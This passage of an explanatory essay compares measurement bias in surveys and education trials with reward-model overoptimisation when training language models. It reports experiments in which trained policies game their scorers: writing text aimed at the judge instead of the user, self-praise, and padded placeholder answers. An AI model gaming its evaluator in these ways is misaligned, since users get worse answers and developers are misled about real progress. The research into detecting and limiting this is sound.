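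Two other teams analysed the same data as Spector's 1987 study, and all three analyses led to different conclusions. Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, attribute the disagreement to the tests each used. Spector tested whether correlations between measures that shared a method differed significantly from correlations between measures with different methods, and concluded that the problem might be a myth. One of the other teams added a method factor to the statistical model, took the improved fit as proof of distortion, and concluded that method variance was a clear danger. The other team checked whether the factor had significant effects on individual measures, and reached a conclusion between those two.

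Bozionelos and Simmering also reviewed 1,710 studies from the 2010–2019 issues of six management journals. The researchers behind those studies had run 606 statistical tests for method effects. They found method variance but no bias in 43 cases, and concluded that the variance had biased the results in only two. In one of those two, correcting for it changed a coefficient from 0.073 to 0.072.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as bias. Bozionelos and Simmering use the term only when method variance is large enough to produce a wrong conclusion, such as finding a relationship where none exists. By that standard, a reported alignment gain of 8 points would be unbiased if the true gain were 5, because the model did improve. A developer choosing between two training methods may still care about the 3-point overstatement.

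Podsakoff and colleagues reply that the sceptics' conclusions rely on poor detection methods. Nearly two-thirds of the 606 tests were versions of Harman's single-factor test, which in its original form indicates a problem only if one factor accounts for more than half of the variance in all the answers. Much less shared method variance than that can distort a correlation. Bozionelos and Simmering also found that researchers who had taken precautions, such as using a second source or a time lag, detected method variance in about 9% of studies, compared with about 10% for those who had taken none. There may have been little method variance to prevent, but insensitive tests would produce the same pattern. Bozionelos and Simmering acknowledge that the tests may be too weak, and that studies with obvious method problems may never be published.

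In their defence, they cite a simulation by Fuller and colleagues in which Harman's test tended to give false alarms, so its negative results might be trustworthy. In the same simulation, method variance had to exceed 60% before it inflated correlations between measures of typical reliability. That threshold can't be general, because in the worked example a method share of 24% made two unrelated traits correlate at 0.24.

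The sceptics' best argument may be that real surveys rarely look like that example. Bozionelos and Simmering cite a median correlation of only 0.16 in published research on human resources and related fields. Podsakoff and colleagues themselves describe an experiment in which people's answers to unrelated questions correlated at 0.04 when the questions were six places apart and 0.09 when they were adjacent. Single questions are noisy, so longer questionnaires would probably show higher correlations. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with a method that adds 0.24 to every correlation.

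These findings fit better with Spector's view that bias depends on the particular combination of method and trait. People may carry an impression from one answer to another mainly when they believe the two things go together. For example, people who find a leader charismatic tend to rate the leader as effective too, whether or not the leader is.

The ratios in the table may also exaggerate the bias, because the second rater may know less. Colleagues have to guess at a person's job satisfaction from behaviour, and company records cover only part of what makes a good employee. Bozionelos and Simmering give the example of personnel policies. A manager can describe the policy on paper, but employees' satisfaction may depend on how they experience it, so the manager's greater independence doesn't make them a better source.

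For example, suppose there is no method variance, and the trait accounts for 41% of the variance in people's ratings of themselves but only 15% in an outsider's ratings of them. The same-source correlation would still be 1.65 times the different-source correlation, which matches the average in the table's first row.

Even with bias, the correlation from a single rater can be closer to the truth than one from different raters, as in the worked example. This may explain why a 2010 meta-analysis by Lance and colleagues, which Bozionelos and Simmering cite, found same-source correlations slightly below different-source ones. They took the unreliability of the measures into account, and fully correcting for it would raise the different-source correlation in the example from 0.205 to its true value of 0.5.

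### Tests written by a programme's designers

A trial compares a treatment group with a control group, so its result is a gain, like the gain from aligning a model. Education researchers usually report this gain as an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

In *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, Slavin and Madden (2009) examined trials from the What Works Clearinghouse, a series of reviews supported by the US government. They called a test treatment-inherent if it covered material that only the treatment group had studied, or used an unusual format that only this group had practised. Most standardised tests count as independent, but a standardised algebra test would be treatment-inherent if the control group had not yet started algebra.

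Five maths trials used both kinds of test. The average effect was 0.43 on the treatment-inherent tests and −0.03 on the independent ones. In five reading trials, the averages were 0.52 and 0.06. Taken at face value, the share of the effect retained on the independent tests is −7% in maths and 12% in reading.

One of the reading trials evaluated Daisy Quest, software that teaches young children to recognise the sounds in words. Children who used it scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than children who had no such lessons, but 0.46 lower than children who learned the same material from a teacher. Slavin and Madden classified the first result as treatment-inherent and the second as independent, although the test was the same and only the comparison group differed. If their reading averages include this trial, as they seem to, the other four trials average about 0.44 for treatment-inherent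 results and 0.19 for independent ones, and the retained share rises to 43%.

The rest of the gap could be real improvement rather than bias. Slavin and Madden imagine a trial of Latin lessons that finds an effect of 2.0 on a Latin test and none on English vocabulary. The pupils have learned Latin, and the Latin test correctly measures that. The retained share is based on the assumption that both scorers measure the same quality, so it is too low when the training scorer measures something narrower that did improve.

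Slavin and Madden were also not neutral, since Slavin's review series, the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, excludes treatment-inherent tests. The Clearinghouse's leaders defended including these tests, arguing that tests differ by degrees in how closely they match a programme, with no clear cutoff.

Larger analyses show a smaller but still substantial gap. Cheung and Slavin's study of 645 evaluations, summarised in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), found effects about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) analysed 54 outcomes from 32 randomised trials. They estimated an average effect of 0.10 on independent tests, 42% of the 0.24 they estimated on researchers' own tests. Few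 of the trials used both kinds of test, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the programmes.

Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) had more trials that used both kinds of test. Their data covered 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies, according to the education site EdCentral. Gilbert and Soland report that the gap between the two kinds of test within the same study was 0.24 to 0.32 standard deviations. Wolf and Harbatkin found that study quality, pupil characteristics and how faithfully schools carried out the programme did not explain the gap. Their results suggest instead that the two kinds of test overlap very little in what they measure.

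A summary from the Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness (SREE, 2020) reports that effects for the same programme were 1.7 times as large when its developer had conducted or funded the study as when the study was independent. Selective publication may explain part of the gap, since the summary mentions some evidence that developers are more likely to leave disappointing results unpublished.

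Gilbert and Soland also had pupils' answers to individual questions. If a programme improves a general skill, the gain should appear fairly evenly across a test. Gains were less even on the researchers' own tests. On one vocabulary test, the effect for the word "settle" was more than 3 standard deviations, compared with an average of about 0.5, although the programme had reportedly not taught that word directly. The unevenness accounted for only about 15% of the gap between the two kinds of test.

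Gilbert and Soland mention coaching and score inflation (a rise in scores without a matching rise in skill) as possible causes of such outliers. Researchers can look for score inflation with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that teachers had no reason to prepare students for. Developers could also borrow the question-by-question analysis. If most of a policy's gain comes from two or three criteria in a rubric, the policy's general quality may have improved less than the total score suggests.

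### What carries over to AI judges

Unlike a survey respondent, an LLM judge with fixed weights has no mood that changes from day to day, so regrading a month later does not provide even the modest protection that a delay gives in surveys. People's wish to stay consistent with their earlier answers has a closer counterpart in LLM judges, but only within a single prompt. When a judge marks several criteria in one reply, its first marks become part of the text from which it produces the later ones. Marking each criterion in a separate call avoids this.

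In surveys, leniency inflates correlations because some respondents are more lenient than others. It matters less with a single judge that is equally lenient toward every answer, because it adds the same amount to scores before and after training and leaves the gain unchanged. Leniency distorts the gain when it depends on something that training can change, such as answer length.

People's assumptions about which qualities go together probably carry over to model judges. A judge may assume that a confident explanation is correct, much as employees assume that a charismatic leader is effective. If the factory study is a guide, these assumptions should affect ratings of vague qualities such as helpfulness more than ratings of facts that a judge can check.

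Parents who have spent months on a behavioural treatment for their child may want to see an improvement, so medical researchers prefer raters who do not know who received the treatment. An LLM judge that sees unlabelled answers is blind in this sense, but blinding does not help if the policy has learned to produce the features that the judge overrates, because those features are in the answers themselves.

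Outside raters who know too little to judge the work are a problem in AI as well. A small model that can't follow a proof may miss a real improvement in mathematics, even if it is completely independent of the training scorer. A low retained share is therefore convincing only if the independent evaluator is competent at the task.

In education trials, Slavin and Madden accept a developer's own test if both groups studied the same content and only the teaching method differed. By the same reasoning, a training scorer is fairer for comparing two algorithms that both used it than for comparing a trained policy with an untrained one. But one of the two algorithms may still exploit the scorer's errors more than the other.

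The size of the gaps in the education studies is harder to apply to language models. During reinforcement learning, a policy in effect takes the final test thousands of times with immediate marks, which pupils do not, so the gap could be larger for language models. It could also be smaller, because many of the school tests covered narrower material than the independent ones, while two LLM judges can grade the same answers for the same quality.

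## Experiments that train on one scorer and grade with another

Researchers who train a language model can save a copy every few dozen steps and have two scorers grade each one, which shows how a gap between the scorers develops. A school trial usually tests pupils only once or twice, so it can show only that a gap exists between two tests. A trustworthy second scorer is hard to find for language models, because collecting human ratings for every copy would be expensive.

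Many experiments treat the scores of a large, capable scorer, the gold-standard judge, as the true quality of an answer. This judge labels a set of answers, and a smaller scorer learns to imitate the labels, much as a reward model normally learns from human preferences. A policy then trains on the smaller scorer's scores while both scorers grade its answers. If the policy's scores rise on the smaller scorer but not on the gold-standard judge, the smaller scorer is wrong by definition.

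This design can't reveal errors that the small scorer learns from the gold-standard judge. The judge labelled the small scorer's training data, so it isn't a strictly independent evaluator.

### The original overoptimisation curves

The design goes back to Gao and colleagues, who used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy's answers against one of these smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters.

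They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The divergence is zero when the two policies give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities become more different. For best-of-$n$ sampling it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

The small reward models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score's gain:

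$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much early optimisation helps and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also fit later results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

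Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where further optimisation begins to do harm. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the whole gain disappears at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance.

The formulas also show what happens to the retained share. The small reward models' scores grew roughly in proportion to $d$. If that growth is $s\,d$, the retained share for best-of-$n$ is

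$$\frac{\alpha - \beta d}{s}$$

The ratio of the gain in gold score to the gain in training score starts at $\alpha/s$ and falls to half that value by the time the gold score peaks. In the earlier model with independent, normally distributed parts, this ratio would stay constant. Much of the overstatement therefore builds up while the policy is still improving, and a developer who waits for quality to fall will notice it late. The result is approximate because a straight line did not fit the small models' scores well.

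Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so a policy could optimise against them for longer. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit scaling law for the amount of data. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller policy because it started with a higher score, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

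Later researchers changed the training method and the scorers. DPO has no separate reward model to track, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) relates the policy's KL divergence from its starting point to win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Overoptimisation is therefore not limited to reinforcement learning or to separate reward models.

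### LLM judges as training scorers

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the experiment with LLM judges. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It scored answers from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were trained as judges on about 164,000 examples.

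The researchers trained two kinds of judge. Non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and scores (distillation). Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold-standard judge's.

The starting policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Each trained for up to 1,200 steps on prompts that the judges had not seen, and both scorers graded its answers to 1,000 further prompts.

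With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the training scorer. The gold score rose at first but then fell severely for every policy. A larger judge delayed the decline and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the decline. The researchers also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with that judge and the Llama policy, and it did not prevent the decline either.

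The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The policies again received nearly the maximum from the training scorer, but this time the gold score rose as well. It increased slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. (With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge it still declined, though less severely than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.)

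Liu, Yu and colleagues then read the answers. In more than 100 examples from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found text aimed at the judge instead of an answer for the user. The gold-standard judge scored this text highly, although it had been instructed to penalise answers written to win a high score. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to stop this, but did not succeed.

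A retained share calculated from these two scorers would have been high, since the gains were large on both. But the true gain for the user was probably negative, because the original Llama model would at least have attempted most of the requests.

The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it scored 89.6% on creative writing. Among the compared models that were not trained in this experiment, it beat all but OpenAI's o3. On hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics, it scored 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

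These scores already include Arena-Hard's statistical adjustment for style, so the adjustment did not expose the problem. But the Qwen policies scored lower on this benchmark, and Liu, Yu and colleagues suspect that the starting model matters.

### Why agreement was a poor guide

Before training any policies, the researchers measured how well each judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on 738 ordinary answers. Developers often choose a judge with tests like this. The table compares the results with what happened in training. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

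| Judge used in training | Agreement | Gold score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Ended in decline |
| 8B, distilled, long reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Ended in decline |
| 8B, distilled, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Lower on average than with long reasoning |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Ended in decline |
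| 4B, distilled, long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | Ended in decline |
| 8B, distilled, short reasoning | 79.9 | Worse decline than with medium reasoning |

The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge more than the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge did, but policies trained with the larger judge declined and those trained with the smaller one did not. Three judges had almost identical agreement, between 85.9 and 86.0, but each led to a different outcome. Agreement predicted outcomes better among the distilled 8-billion-parameter judges, where longer reasoning improved both agreement and the gold score.

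The test answers came from ordinary models that had never trained against these judges, so a judge with high agreement on them is usually right about ordinary answers. Training a policy against a judge, however, favors whatever answers the judge overrates, and the judge may badly overrate a kind of answer that none of the test models would write.

The table also shows that the gold score rose to a high level only when the judge was trained on the gold-standard judge's long written reasoning. Plausibly, the distilled judges acquired some of the gold-standard judge's errors along with its knowledge, so both overrated the same outputs. In the measurement model, distillation would then have raised the correlation between the two judges' method parts, and with it the apparent retained share.

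Agreement can still be useful when the differences between judges are large. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate training judges with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of rubric criteria in both medicine and science, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% and 76%. Training with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, led to much more reward hacking, as one would expect from its lower agreement.

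The direction of the errors probably mattered too. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria, compared with about 5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Training reinforces responses that earn undeserved credit but not those that are wrongly rejected, so a judge's false acceptance rate may be more informative than its overall agreement.

### Weaknesses that different judges share

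GPT-4.1 took no part in training the Llama policies, and Arena-Hard used different prompts and a different form of judging. The policies' success there shows that an evaluator can share a training scorer's weakness without being the same model. OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the result doesn't show that the weakness is universal. A judge from another company might have given the policies low scores.

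Wang, Hao and colleagues found similar evidence in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately giving a training judge a known flaw. A Qwen3.5-27B judge first scored each answer with a rubric, which gave the clean score. A second copy of the judge then checked for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and answers with that feature received a bonus of 0.5. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the clean score plus any bonus and compared it with the same model trained on the clean score alone.

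The table shows the results for policies that trained on instruction-following prompts.

| Policy | Instruction-following benchmark | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for a particular format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The policy that learned to praise itself lost eight points on the instruction-following benchmark. Its Arena-Hard score, however, was slightly higher than before training and two points higher than the score of the policy trained without a bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that self-praise happened to match the preferences of Arena-Hard's judge, though chance could explain some of these small differences. When the researchers trained on medical prompts instead, the bonus for self-praise lowered the Arena-Hard score to 8.5.

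Mahmoud and colleagues looked at shared weaknesses more directly by classifying 53,447 cases in which a training judge accepted a criterion that the whole panel rejected. In 36% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

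GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both. A better judge may therefore have the same weaknesses as a worse one but show them less often. Both judges come from OpenAI, though, and would need to be compared with judges from other families.

### Rubric rewards with a held-out judge

Several recent studies train a policy on one judge's rubric scores and grade it with a different, sometimes unrelated, judge, without first training the small judge to imitate the large one. This is closer to what developers do, but it makes the second judge's scores harder to interpret because they are not correct by definition.

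In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on scores from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model on benchmarks whose questions and criteria were not in the training data. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, both graders' scores rose at first. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

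Since GPT-4o-mini may be more lenient, Yang, Guo and colleagues rely on the divergence of the two curves, not the difference between 72% and 28%. They acknowledge that Claude's errors could also have changed as the policy's answers changed. But the answers support the hacking explanation. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

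The medical results allow a rough estimate of the retained share. The gap between the judges widened from 29 points to an average of 40.3 late in training. If 29 points was the gap before training, GPT-4o-mini reported 11.3 points more improvement than Claude did. With $g$ as Claude's gain in points, the retained share is

$$\frac{g}{g + 11.3}$$

The retained share is 47% for a gain of 10 points and 64% for a gain of 20. Claude's late score was 28.2%, so if the policy started at zero or above, its gain was at most 28.2 points and the retained share was at most 71%. Between the peak and the end of training, the retained share of the additional gain was negative, because one score rose while the other fell.

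Mahmoud and colleagues measured something similar for each 25-step stretch of training. They took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated what fraction, by rubric weight, all three panel members rejected. Subtracting this from 100% gives an upper limit on the share of new credit that the panel confirmed. This differs slightly from a retained share because it ignores criteria that the policy stopped meeting.

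| Training judge and subject | New credit not rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 61%, falling to 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 37%, falling to 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 79–85%, no downward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 72–81%, no downward trend |

The choice of training judge made a large difference. With GPT-4o-mini, the panel rejected most of the new medical credit by the end of training, and this share grew by a similar amount with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. With GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected less than half of the new credit throughout training. These rejection rates may be too low, because rejection had to be unanimous and one panel member, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as both training judges. If it shares their leniency, it will sometimes have prevented a rejection.

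All of these shares also depend on accepting the rubric as the measure of quality, as the reversal described earlier shows. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% without it. After training, answers were nearly three times as long, and the judges' average rating of overall quality had fallen from 4.9 to 3.9 out of 7. Measuring quality by the rubric therefore gives a retained share of around 80%, while using the judges' overall impression gives a negative one.

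*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates real gains from false ones most cleanly, because it used deliberately flawed judges and so the false part of the score was known exactly. In six of the eight combinations of flaw and subject, the policy learned to exploit the flaw. After that, the total score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell, so the retained share of any further gain was zero or negative. In the other two, the policy never exploited the flaw, perhaps because the rewarded feature was too rare in that subject for the policy to produce it often by chance.

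On HealthBench, the policy trained on the clean score, with no bonus, improved by 4.6 points. With a bonus for particular words, the policy improved by 1.6 points, about 35% as much, and with a bonus for a certain tone it improved by 0.4 points, about 9% as much. With a bonus for self-praise, it lost 6.7 points.

Policies took between 68 and 478 steps to find a flaw. They found it sooner when the rewarded feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. We would expect this from causal Goodhart, since training reinforces the feature along with the real quality before the two stop occurring together. The evidence is suggestive at best because there were only six cases.

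### Stopping early

In most of these experiments the gold score rose before it fell, so a developer who stops in time can keep a real gain. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini described earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues report that the HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%. By these figures the policy lost 19% of its gain, slightly less than the quarter stated in the paper's text. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%. Training too long with the weaker judge therefore lowered the score by 1.6 points, less than the 2.6-point gap between the peak scores reached with the two judges.

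*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that moderate optimisation can work even when the scorer is closely related to the model being trained. A frozen copy of the starting policy, Qwen-3-30B, graded research plans with rubrics drawn from published papers. The researchers penalised plans of more than 750 words because early runs had produced much longer ones. They also made the grader list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it, which made the grader stricter and brought its scores closer to those of stronger judges.

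The frozen copy's scores rose throughout training, but scores from a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, began to diverge from them after about 120 steps. The finished policies still scored 10–15% higher than the starting model, in relative terms, on the average of GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Human experts also preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons. Goel and colleagues plot the frozen copy's scores without listing them, so the share of the gain that remained under the other judges is unclear, but it was evidently well above zero.

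One of the three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, was not fully independent because the researchers had used it to guide development and decide when to stop. Given the human preference, this probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide weaker support in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They had language models judge pairs of their own answers, then trained the models on those preferences with DPO. Giving the judge a reference answer from DeepSeek-V3 added an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard over the same procedure without references. This suggests that more information can help a model judge its own work more usefully. But both benchmarks rely on LLM judges, and Liu, Yu and colleagues showed that such a judge can be badly wrong.

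It is hard to know when to stop training. A fixed number of steps won't work if a policy may start exploiting a flaw in the scorer at step 68 or at step 478. A KL penalty isn't a reliable substitute either. It made no useful difference in the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues. In a smaller test by Goel and colleagues, graded by Claude 4 Sonnet, a policy trained with the penalty satisfied 23.3% of rubric items, compared with 29.7% for one trained without it.

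Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and then calculate how probable those answers would be if the policy had not seen the rubric. As training succeeds, the policy becomes more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In their runs, this measure's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. For three sizes of policy trained with GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, stopping when the measure peaked lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training judge's score peaked. But the measure depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal problems with qualities that the rubric omits.

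Another option is to slow the decline. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion always earns a reward. For the 8-billion-parameter science policy, leaving out about half the criteria raised Claude's average late score from 50.4% to 57.4%. The peak rose only from 67.5% to 69.8%, so the main benefit was keeping more of the early gain.

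Monitoring the gold-standard judge's score would not have shown Liu, Yu and colleagues when to stop training against their reasoning judges. The score rose fastest late in training, when the policies had probably learned to get high scores without answering the prompt. Reading a sample of answers at each checkpoint would have been a better safeguard. A held-out judge used to choose the stopping point is also no longer independent, so measuring the final gain requires another evaluator.

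## Experiments that vary how closely teacher and judge are related

A policy can pick up a scorer's preferences through fine-tuning on text the scorer wrote, as well as through rewards. Li and colleagues measured how much preference leakage this fine-tuning causes. They trained pairs of models that differed only in which language model had written their training answers, then had both of those language models judge each pair.

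### Teachers that grade their own students

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B separately on answers from three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, to the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, giving three students per base model. They used pre-trained versions of the base models because instruction-tuned ones may already have learned from other models' text. The students then answered the 500 Arena-Hard questions and those of AlpacaEval 2.0, and the teachers compared the answers in pairs.

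Take two teachers, A and B. Let $w_{AA}$ be the win rate of A's student when A is the judge, and $w_{AB}$ the same student's win rate when B is the judge. With $w_{BB}$ and $w_{BA}$ defined in the same way for B's student, the leakage score simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{w_{AA}-w_{AB}}{w_{AA}+w_{AB}}+\frac{w_{BB}-w_{BA}}{w_{BB}+w_{BA}}\right]$$

Two Mistral models, one trained on GPT-4o's outputs and the other on Gemini's, were compared on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1%, but Gemini gave that student 36.8%. Gemini's student therefore received 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o. The preference leakage score for this pair is 18.4%, which means that each judge's win rate for its own student was, on average, 18.4% higher than the mean of the two judges' win rates for that student.

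If both fractions equal $s$, each student's win rate is $(1+s)/(1-s)$ times as high when its own teacher judges as when the other teacher does. The score for this pair, averaged over the two benchmarks, was 23.6%, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. Without ties, a student would win 61.8% of comparisons under the related judge and 38.2% under the other. The other judge taught the rival student, so it isn't neutral. If the two judges are equally biased, an independent evaluator would give each student 50%, and the related judge inflates the win rate by about 12 points, half the 24-point gap between the judges.

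The table gives the average scores for all pairs, including some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Li and colleagues added later.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
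| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. A zero means that the two judges agree about which student is better, which could be because neither is biased or because their preferences are similar. A human check on 100 AlpacaEval questions suggests that Llama 3.3 really was the least biased of the original three judges. Gemini favoured its students most, with GPT-4o in between.

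The amount of favouritism seems to depend on which two styles are competing, much as Spector argued that method variance depends on the combination of method and trait. A simpler model gives each judge a fixed amount of favouritism and treats a pair's score as the sum of the two. For the Mistral students of the original three teachers, this gives about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama, the same order as in the human check. But Claude's amount would have to be 7 points to explain its result with GPT-4o and −8 to explain its result with Gemini. The exact figures are rough, since the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7% when Li and colleagues reworded the judging prompt.

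Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming. It was also somewhat higher for smaller student models, at 26.8% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 23.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn the features that recur in every answer, such as format.

### Distant relatives

Li and colleagues then tested teachers and judges that were less closely related, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families. The last column expresses each score as the ratio of the related judge's win rate to the other judge's, assuming the symmetric case.

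| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 1.62 |
| Teacher learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% | 1.57 |
| Teacher learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% | 1.48 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% | 1.20 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 1.06 |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's text wrote answers, and a fresh Mistral model was trained on those answers. GPT-4o favoured this second-generation student almost as much as one trained directly on its text. A developer who has never used the judge's text can therefore still have a leakage problem if an open model in the pipeline was trained on it.

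In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the different-series test, the judges were the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. When a judge often guesses, every win rate moves towards 50%, which lowers the score, so some of the drop from 8.9% to 2.8% may come from noisy judging rather than the greater distance between teacher and judge.

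Li and colleagues replaced part of a teacher's answers in the training data with human-written text or with answers from many other models. Leakage fell only in proportion to the share replaced, and they found no threshold for the teacher's share below which it disappeared.

Their attempt to find leakage on public leaderboards is much less convincing. They compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which they class as students of the GPT family, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. That is a total of four places among about 40 models, which could easily be chance. The teacher and judge are also only distantly related. According to *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024), the answers in ShareGPT, the conversations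 used to train Vicuna, came from GPT-3.5. In the controlled experiment, a relationship that distant produced hardly any leakage.

### Written answers and preference labels

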